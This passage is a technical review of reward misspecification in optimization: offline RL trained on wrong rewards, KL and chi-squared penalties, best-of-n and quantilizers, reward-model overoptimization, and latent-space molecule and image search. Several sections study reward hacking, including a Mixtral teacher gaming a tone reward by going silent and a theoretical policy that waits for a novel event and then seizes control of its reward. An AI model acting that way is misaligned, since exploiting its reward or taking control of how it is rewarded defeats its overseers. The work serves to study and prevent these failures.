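High benchmark scores are weaker evidence for this theory than they seem. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline methods on data after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the data, and better than plain imitation of the data. Some beat the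 policy trained on the true rewards. Similar effects appeared with five methods, including CQL and IQL, on dozens of datasets.

A small grid world shows how this can happen. Reaching a key gives a reward of 1, and touching lava gives −1. The experimenters cut recordings short when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever, so the longest recordings were those that ended at the key. A pessimistic method assigns low value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it favors the behavior in the longest recordings. Agents trained this way reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while imitation failed.

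The same reasoning works for negated rewards. If no reward is below −1 and γ is 0.99, the worst possible total is −100. A policy that stays within the data and receives −0.5 per step has an expected total of −50, so leaving the data looks worse even though every step within it has a negative reward.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data in the long run. If nearly every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. They recommend also training on wrong rewards, to measure how much of a method's performance comes from the reward and how much from pessimism and the choice of data. If a method scored 90 with the true rewards and 80 with every reward set to zero, the true rewards would account for only 10 points.

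This is an advantage only if the people who collected the data recorded just safe and competent behaviour, since the policy can then be safe even if its reward is wrong. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They also found that broader data can make a method more sensitive to errors in the reward, because the policy then has more ways to stay within the data.

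### Learning without an explicit penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual penalties are often unnecessary. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment, treats each as equally likely to be correct, and uses a single model throughout each simulated run. The policy has a memory and maximizes its average reward across the models, so it can learn to test an uncertain action, observe the result and adjust.

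Suppose a policy has 100 pulls on a bandit with two arms, and the log contains only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. With a large enough penalty for straying from the data, the policy always pulls the first arm and expects a total reward of 50. A policy with memory could instead try the second arm ten times and then choose between them. If the second arm gives a reward only 20% of the time and the policy goes back to the first, the expected total falls to 47. If the second arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the policy keeps using it, the expected total rises to 80. This advantage depends on repeated decisions and tolerable mistakes, so it would not help someone choosing a single aircraft design to build.

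NEUBAY reduces the effect of overrated actions by simulating much further ahead than most methods do. A target based on H simulated steps adds up H predicted rewards, then adds γ^H times the value function's prediction for the state reached. With γ = 0.99, that prediction has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. An overrated action at the end of a long run therefore has little effect, but errors in the environment models have more time to build up. NEUBAY limits these errors by stopping a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It doesn't subtract this measure of uncertainty from the reward. Stopping runs earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, reduced the average score on 12 robot-movement datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

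The best conservative method scored 83.6 on those datasets, and the best conservative methods that use a learned environment model also led on the other three benchmarks, by 73.3 to 64.7, 28.1 to 21.1 and 64.9 to 28.8. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of those leads were statistically significant. Its results depended on the data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
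|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY without changing the rest of the design, which is a fairer test of the penalty. On the 12 movement datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average score (80.4), while the largest reduced it to 57.4. Scores rose on some individual tasks and fell on others. On one of the hopping datasets, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On four maze tasks, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

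*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPO, a method that trains ten environment models and gives more weight to those whose predictions agree with the current value function. The paper calls PSPO "pessimism-free", which is misleading because the method penalizes the policy's KL divergence from the policy that produced the data, though it doesn't penalize disagreement between the models. In the idealized version, an action that the original policy never took keeps a probability of zero. Removing the KL penalty lowered the scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the dataset.

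PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 movement datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competing method. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

Wang and colleagues keep the penalty but apply it selectively. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and uses a diffusion model trained on the log to restore it. If the restoration error is large, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar. A second model then predicts the state the action would lead to. If that state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state after the best familiar action, DOSER gives the action a bonus. Otherwise, it lowers the action's value towards the lowest possible total reward.

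DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine movement datasets, and a version that penalized all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6. Penalizing selectively therefore added less than two points on average, and at most about four on any dataset. To decide whether to spare an action that isn't in the log, DOSER also has to predict its result, and a search could exploit errors in that prediction. Wang and colleagues found that narrow datasets needed a stronger penalty and varied datasets did better with a weaker one, which fits the pattern Ni and colleagues found.

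The averages in the three papers cover different datasets, but all three papers include the same nine combinations of robot and data type. Averaging the published scores over these nine gives a rough comparison:

| Method | Main restraint | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Ends simulated runs where models disagree | 75.3 |
| IQL | Learns from recorded actions only | 77.0 |
| CQL | Lowers the values of the policy's actions | 77.6 |
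| MOPO | Penalizes uncertain predictions | 85.2 |
| DOSER | Penalizes selected unfamiliar actions | 93.2 |
| NEUBAY | Stops simulated runs where models disagree, without a penalty | 96.2 |
| VIPO | Conservative, with a learned environment model | 100.8 |
| PSPO | Penalizes KL divergence from the original policy | 101.7 |

(Wang and colleagues print an average of 83.3 for IQL, but the nine scores in their table average 77.0.)

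The newer methods clearly improve on the early conservative ones, but the two methods with the highest averages still use some form of conservatism. NEUBAY would also average about 102 if it had used the penalty on the one hopping dataset where the penalty helped so much. But choosing the penalty separately for each dataset requires knowing how well the resulting policies perform. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings per dataset by running the policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice, including for the methods they compared against. Someone who has only the log can't do this and may get much lower scores from any of these methods.

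## Limiting how far a policy moves from a reference policy

Developers of language models, and some developers of image models, use a KL penalty like PSPO's when training on a learned reward. For a language model, an action is a whole answer to a prompt, and the reference policy is usually the model before this training.

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference π_ref is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over answers a drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if π sometimes gives an answer that the reference never gives.

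### What the penalty does to each answer

As in the derivation by Hahami and colleagues, training aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the result. If r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a, this requires r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) to have the same value for every answer, which gives

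π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponentially tilted distribution.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 2. With β = 0.5, the optimized policy gives the higher-reward answer exp(4), or about 55, times as often as the other. With β = 2 the ratio is only 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is 485 million. A high enough reward can also outweigh rarity under the reference. If one answer is a million times rarer than another under the reference, the two become equally likely once the rare answer's reward is higher by β ln(1,000,000), which is 6.9 for β = 0.5. If the gap is larger, the policy gives the rare answer more often, even if that answer is bad.

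Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Z cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, which has the same kinds of error as a separate one.

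### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling limits the distance from the reference without a penalty, because the search only sees n of the reference's answers. Let u be the share of reference answers that score below a given answer. Taking the best of n makes that answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives a KL divergence of

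ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The ratio is never above n, so taking the best of 16 makes no answer more than 16 times as likely.

A quantilizer also limits the ratio. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's paper on the idea with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the reference's actions makes each of those actions 100 times as likely and never takes the others. The expected amount of any harm, including harms nobody anticipated, can therefore be at most 100 times what it is under the reference.

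If one reference action in a million would cause a crash, the quantilizer causes a crash in at most one action in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could cause a crash 38% of the time, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which allows the ratio to be very large for a few actions.

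The guarantee is only useful if the reference rarely does harm. It also weakens quickly over a sequence of separate choices. Taking the top 1% at each of five steps can make a sequence up to 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely as it is under the reference, so the quantilizer should choose among whole plans. The limit applies to good actions too. If only one reference plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer that takes the top 1% picks one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

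### How the true reward peaks and declines

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens as a language model moves away from its reference. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They had it label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and scored those answers with the large model.

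The true reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The gain on this curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

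Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with the two causes of exploitation described earlier. If the reward model's errors were simple noise, such as independent Gaussian errors, the true reward would rise more slowly than the predicted reward but would never fall. They therefore attribute most of the decline, and so most of b, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

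Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty mattered less than its wide use suggests. It let the policy reach a higher predicted reward at a given KL divergence, but the true reward at that divergence was no higher. The penalty affected the true reward in a similar way to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning without the penalty. The finding fits the results of Coste and colleagues. With a single reward model, they stopped exploitation only when the penalty was strong enough to greatly reduce performance.

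Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A KL limit that worked for one method is therefore a poor guide for another.

Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the truth. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. Lambert, in slides for a course on training with human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in practice in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and fall.

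### How the useful distance grows with the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the reference is at most

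σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two parts of the minimum come from separate limits. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian. Tilting the policy towards higher rewards, until its KL divergence from the reference is K nats, raises the average reward by σ√(2K), and no other policy with the same divergence can raise it more. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Once K exceeds ln(2M), the data can't support any further gain.

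The allowed distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the most favorable case, p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful KL divergence from 7.6 to 14.5 nats and raises the limit on the gain by 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They searched with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192, and by reweighting the same answers with exponential tilting. For the smallest model with best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

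Plain ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root of ln M for the smallest model, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The proof also doesn't account for a reward model's ability to score answers that nobody compared, which is the main reason for training one. Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model to locate each peak, so the results show how much gain was available but not whether a developer would have known where to stop.

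### When rare errors are enormous

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in average reward. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the scorer overestimates an answer's reward by t with a probability of about 1/t². A policy that raises the probability of an error of 1,000 from one in a million to 1% increases the average predicted reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that picks an answer with an error of a million once in 100,000 times also adds 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

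*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whenever the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, some policies have an arbitrarily high predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Nearly all their answers are ones the reference policy would give, so their true value may be no better than the reference's. If the errors are Gaussian, large errors are so rare that making them common enough to raise the average predicted reward requires a larger KL divergence the larger the errors are. When errors have such light tails and are independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

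Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random text and of a chatbot's answers mostly looked close to Gaussian, although one set was ambiguous. They also ran an optimizer to find text that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best text it found 1% of the time would have diverged from the reference policy by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

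So the failure is provably possible but has not been seen in these models. The test measured rewards, not errors, which are hard to observe. The favorable result assumes an independence that probably doesn't hold in practice. Training also might not find the policies in the proof, since many others score well. A reward function with an upper limit rules out the extreme case with little downside, but it doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation, in which a policy gives many moderately overrated answers.

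### A penalty on the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even when rewards are limited, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. Let C be the average ratio over the policy's answers, which is one way to measure how poorly the reference's data cover the policy. The average size of the reward model's error on the policy's answers is then at most

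√(C × mean squared error on the reference's answers)

Penalizing C therefore directly penalizes the possible error. KL divergence can be small even when the possible error is large. The policy that picked a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a C of about 101. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL penalty lets an answer become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty lets it become at most about 11 times as likely.

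An example adapted from the paper shows the effect. The reference policy gives a familiar answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 200 times. All its remaining answers are worth 0. In about 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, so the reward model has no data showing which of them is good. Suppose it scores the bad one as the good one. The table gives the resulting policies for β = 0.1 and for the β that works best for each penalty in this case.

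| Penalty | β | Share of overrated answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.10 | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL | 0.22 | 8% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.10 | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.07 | 4% | 0.48 |

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty produces a worse policy than the reference, which averages 0.255. A better β recovers most of the loss, but the combined penalty still does better and is less sensitive to the choice of β. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined penalty's advantage grows with the size of the dataset.

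Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Its single-policy guarantee is that its shortfall from any comparison policy is proportional to √(C/n), where C is now calculated for the comparison policy and n is the number of preference comparisons. By contrast, DPO needs good coverage of every policy it might choose.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data with the usual β of 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β ten times smaller, χPO won 51.6% after four passes and DPO 0.5%. The same β constrains χPO more than DPO, so these results are better evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β than that it performs better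 at its best setting. This tolerance is useful because the best β in theory depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. When C is unknown, the guarantee weakens to C/√n, and a comparison policy with C = 100 requires 100 times as much data as it would if C were known.

### An ensemble for data from an unknown source

The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the reference policy produced the answers in the data. Developers often use answers from other companies' models, and can't look up how likely those models were to give each answer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that doesn't need those probabilities.

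PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To combine the policies, it adjusts their probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each answer, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three policies give one answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 and another answer 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, the first answer ends up eight times as likely as the second. Averaging would make it only about twice as likely.

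Computing these probabilities would require listing all possible answers, which is infeasible, but PEPO can still sample from the distribution exactly. It draws an answer from one of the policies, then keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. Sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree, because more answers are rejected.

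Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee that does not require knowing C or the source of the data. However, the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and its error bound grows with the number of possible answers, so it is far too loose for a language model. Most of their experiments use a faster approximation that combines the policies word by word.

On data that included answers from GPT-4, PEPO's policies won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial model when that was a Llama model and 87.2% when it was a Mistral model, while χPO's won 70.7% and 82.8%. These figures are from the best point in each method's training, which a developer would have to identify. Adding more policies eventually made results worse, because each policy learned from less data. The policies also start from the same language model, so PEPO has the same weakness as other ensembles: a bad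 answer that every policy overrates keeps its high probability.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

A language model's reference policy is a prediction of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to that prediction without staying close to what people would actually write.

The KL divergence between two policies depends on which one is measured from the other. Training an imitator penalizes it heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from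 the people.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that the gap can be large for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could predict people's behavior. It starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, then updates the weights on the evidence. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened so far and is simple to describe.
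2. Take any program that predicts people well, and add an instruction to pursue maximum reward once the event happens.
3. The two programs have made the same predictions about everything up to now, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other. The changed program keeps its initial disadvantage, which depends only on the length of the added instruction.
4. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the changed behavior at least 2⁻³⁰ of the weight it gives to ordinary behavior.
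5. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward for the rest of its existence, at a total cost of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

The instruction has to describe the event, the reward and a target level of performance, and all three descriptions may be short. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The result is dangerous if the surest way to get a near-perfect reward is harmful, for example if a system can take control of how people reward it.

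No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy, acting as a teacher, to get replies with a positive tone from another copy, acting as a student. KL divergence over the whole conversation was strictly limited to 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student fall silent too, and an empty reply reliably earned a neutral score. Switching to silence used most of the KL budget, but staying silent added almost no further divergence. A separate language model preferred the original teacher's conversations to those of the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to those of the 20-nat version in 89%.

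Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who answers friendly remarks with repeated silence. So the policy was probably further from human behavior than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL divergence per word was lower, so they recommend that developers watch the total KL divergence. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behavior with little KL divergence, but it doesn't test whether the most rewarding plans of a highly capable system would also be simple.

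### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible explanation of people's behavior. Suppose three such explanations give one action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the only other action 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The imitator gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person what to do.

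If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action people would never take, so a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can't take that action either. The requests for help also become rare over time.

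Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic set of explanations. An ensemble could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important explanations. The method also needs people available to help, and it may prevent a system from doing much better than people in ways they would never try.

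PEPO combines its policies by a similar rule but scales the lowest probabilities back up, so it is designed to always give an answer. Barla and colleagues suggest a future version could reply "I do not know" after its sampler rejects too many answers in a row.

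## Searching the latent space of a generative model

A KL penalty discourages unusual answers, but a search can still reach them if the reward is high enough. A generative model can restrict the search more directly. Developers first train a decoder on many valid examples to turn short lists of numbers, called codes, into candidates that resemble the examples. The search then looks for the code with the highest score and decodes it.

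The best-known application is molecule design. Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, note that chemists have made only about 10⁸ substances, while estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules range from 10²³ to 10⁶⁰. Molecules change in discrete steps, so a search can't follow a gradient from one to the next, but it can follow a gradient through a continuous space of codes. The decoder can also learn from molecules whose properties nobody has measured, which are far more plentiful than measured ones.

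### How a variational autoencoder works

Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder turns each example into a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate. Training draws a random code from this distribution, and the decoder turns the code into a probability distribution over candidates. The two networks learn to maximize

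(average log probability of the original example) − (KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard Gaussian)

If training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, the encoder could give each example its own isolated point, with meaningless gaps between them. The KL term penalizes this. For each coordinate it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero for m = 0 and s = 1 but 3.8 nats for m = 2 and s = 0.1. The encoder therefore spreads each example over a region of codes, and the decoder must produce sensible output throughout that region. After training, decoding codes drawn from a standard Gaussian generates new candidates.

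The networks read and wrote molecules as SMILES strings, which describe a molecule's atoms and bonds in text. One model was trained on 250,000 commercially available drug-like molecules and represented each molecule as a code of 196 numbers. Another network was trained at the same time to predict chemical properties from the codes, and this joint training moved molecules with high property values towards one region and those with low values towards another.

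Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian process to predict an objective from the codes of 2,000 molecules, and searched for codes with high predictions. The objective was five times an estimate of drug-likeness minus a score for how hard the molecule is to make. Starting from molecules in the bottom 10%, the search consistently found better ones than random sampling or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates molecules and keeps the best. A program can calculate this objective for any molecule, so the result shows that the search worked but not that its molecules would make good drugs.

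### Finding images that activate one unit

The same method can show what a single unit in an image classifier responds to. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used the activity of one unit, such as the output for "candle", as the score. Earlier work had shown that changing pixels freely produces unrealistic images that activate the unit but look nothing like what it learned to detect. Nguyen and colleagues instead searched the codes of an image generator and got images that looked almost real, with natural colours and often a single coherent object.

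The generator alone was not enough, and the pictures improved substantially when Nguyen and colleagues limited each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real images. They chose the search settings by looking at the pictures, because a unit's activity didn't predict whether people could recognize a picture.

Realistic images might reflect what the generator tends to produce more than what the unit responds to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the search found cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details for the units trained on altered photographs. This makes the images better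 evidence about the units, but it also means that the generator, which was trained on ordinary photographs, could still produce scrambled objects when they scored higher.

A realistic image can also score highly for the wrong reason. The image found for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass, which suggests that the unit had learned to respond to the surroundings as well as to the mower.

### Codes far from the encoded data

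A decoder produces an output for every code, including codes unlike any it received in training. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues warned of "dead areas" where codes decode to invalid strings, such as those that open a ring of atoms without closing it. The share of valid strings from their decoders ranged from 70% to less than 1%.

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Constrained Bayesian optimization for automatic chemical design using variational autoencoders*, checked whether searches end up in such areas. They used Bayesian optimization, which repeatedly uses a scorer to pick a promising candidate, measures the candidate and refits the scorer. They decoded the codes that the search picked, as well as codes of training molecules with about 1%, 10% and 50% noise added. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew and was lowest for the search's codes. Far from the data, the decoder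 often produced methane, whose string is the single letter C, the most common character in the notation.

They list three causes of dead areas: codes that are very improbable under the standard Gaussian, more latent dimensions than the data need, and gaps in the training examples. The usual precaution, searching only a box around the centre, handles the first badly because samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. In *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025) encoded 5,000 random training molecules with a 128-dimensional VAE and found 95% of the codes in a shell 0.06 thick, compared with about 2.8 for samples from a standard Gaussian.

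Suppose the shell's radius is √128, or 11.3, as it would be for Gaussian samples. A random point in a box that extends from −δ to δ in every coordinate lies about 6.5δ from the centre. With δ = 1, practically all points are too close to the centre, and with δ = 3 they are too far away. Even with δ = 1.73, which puts the average distance at 11.3, only about 5% of points fall within the shell itself.

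### Keeping to codes that decode well

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato trained a classifier to predict whether a code would decode to a realistic molecule, which they defined as a valid one whose string is longer than five characters. They trained it on 117,440 codes of known molecules that decoded to realistic molecules in more than 20% of attempts, and on an equal number of random codes from the box, which they labelled as failures. The search multiplied each code's expected improvement by its predicted probability of decoding successfully. The table compares searches with and without this constraint.

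| Result | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules, range over five runs | 12–51% | 86–97% |
| Average percentile of new molecules, penalized log P | 36 | 92 |
| Average percentile of new molecules, drug-likeness | 11 | 79 |
| Novel molecules that pass drug-chemistry filters | 6.6% | 35.7% |

The percentiles compare new molecules with the training data. The constraint improved both validity and scores, so avoiding dead areas of the latent space did little harm here. But the constrained search produced only slightly more distinct new molecules than the unconstrained one, because many codes decoded to the same molecule.

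This classifier needs a program that can check validity, which doesn't exist for every kind of candidate. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, measure how uncertain the decoder is instead. They make several versions of it by randomly switching off units and calculate

(entropy of the versions' average output) − (average entropy of each version's output)

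If one version of the decoder assigns all its probability to molecule A for a given code and another assigns all of it to molecule B, the result is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both assign equal probability to A and B, the result is zero, because the code is ambiguous in the same way under both versions. Calculating the entropies exactly would require summing over every possible molecule, so Notin and colleagues estimate them from molecules the decoder is likely to produce.

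The search can subtract a multiple of this uncertainty from the objective, or reject any code whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for the training data. Neither requires retraining the decoder. In one demonstration, the goal was to draw the thickest possible handwritten 3. An unconstrained search would end in a white blob, but with the threshold the digits grew thicker and remained recognizable. As with any ensemble, the versions of the decoder can share a mistake. The method also measures only uncertainty about what a code decodes to, so it can't show whether the scorer rates the result correctly.

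LOL-BO, a method from 2022, stays near codes that have already worked by searching local regions centred on the most promising candidates so far, and it adapts these regions as it goes (Vu, Martinelli and Lähdesmäki, 2026, *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*). It also updates the scorer and the generator together during the search. Moss and colleagues object that the local regions are still boxes, so they can't follow the shell either.

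### Valid candidates that are still bad

A decoder can produce molecules that are valid but undesirable. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues found that their decoder's molecules sometimes contained groups of atoms that were unstable or hard to make. Even with the validity constraint, nearly two thirds of the novel molecules in Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato's experiment failed filters that drug companies and others use to reject unsuitable compounds.

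Better decoding can also help a search maximize the wrong objective. The penalized log P objective in the table gives higher scores to molecules that dissolve more readily in an oily liquid than in water. The constraint raised the best score per run from 1.45–2.81 to 3.62–4.01. But Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato note that a drug's log P should be within a certain range rather than as high as possible, and that they used this objective only to compare methods.

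In another experiment, they searched for solar-cell molecules without access to the true efficiencies, so they used a neural network to predict them. The network's typical error was 0.68 on its training molecules and 1.00 on others. The new molecules had an average predicted efficiency above the 90th percentile, but the search had maximized the same network's predictions, so this average doesn't show whether the molecules were efficient or the predictions were too high.

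*Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) separates two things that a generative model can represent: where the scorer is likely to be accurate, and which candidates are realistic. The two can differ widely. In the original molecule search, the generator was trained on 250,000 molecules and the Gaussian process scorer on 2,000, so the generator could produce many realistic molecules about which the scorer had little information. Training the generator on the scorer's own examples would prevent much of this but also rule out more good candidates.

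### Predicting a value from a code

The encoder learns to preserve what the decoder needs, so it may not place molecules with similar values close together. A small change in a molecule can then move its code a long way, so a scorer fitted to the codes has to learn a much more irregular function than one fitted to the molecules. Moss and colleagues ran the same search with both kinds of scorer on 25 molecule-design tasks. In their published averages, the scorer fitted to molecules did better on 20 tasks and worse on three, but many differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

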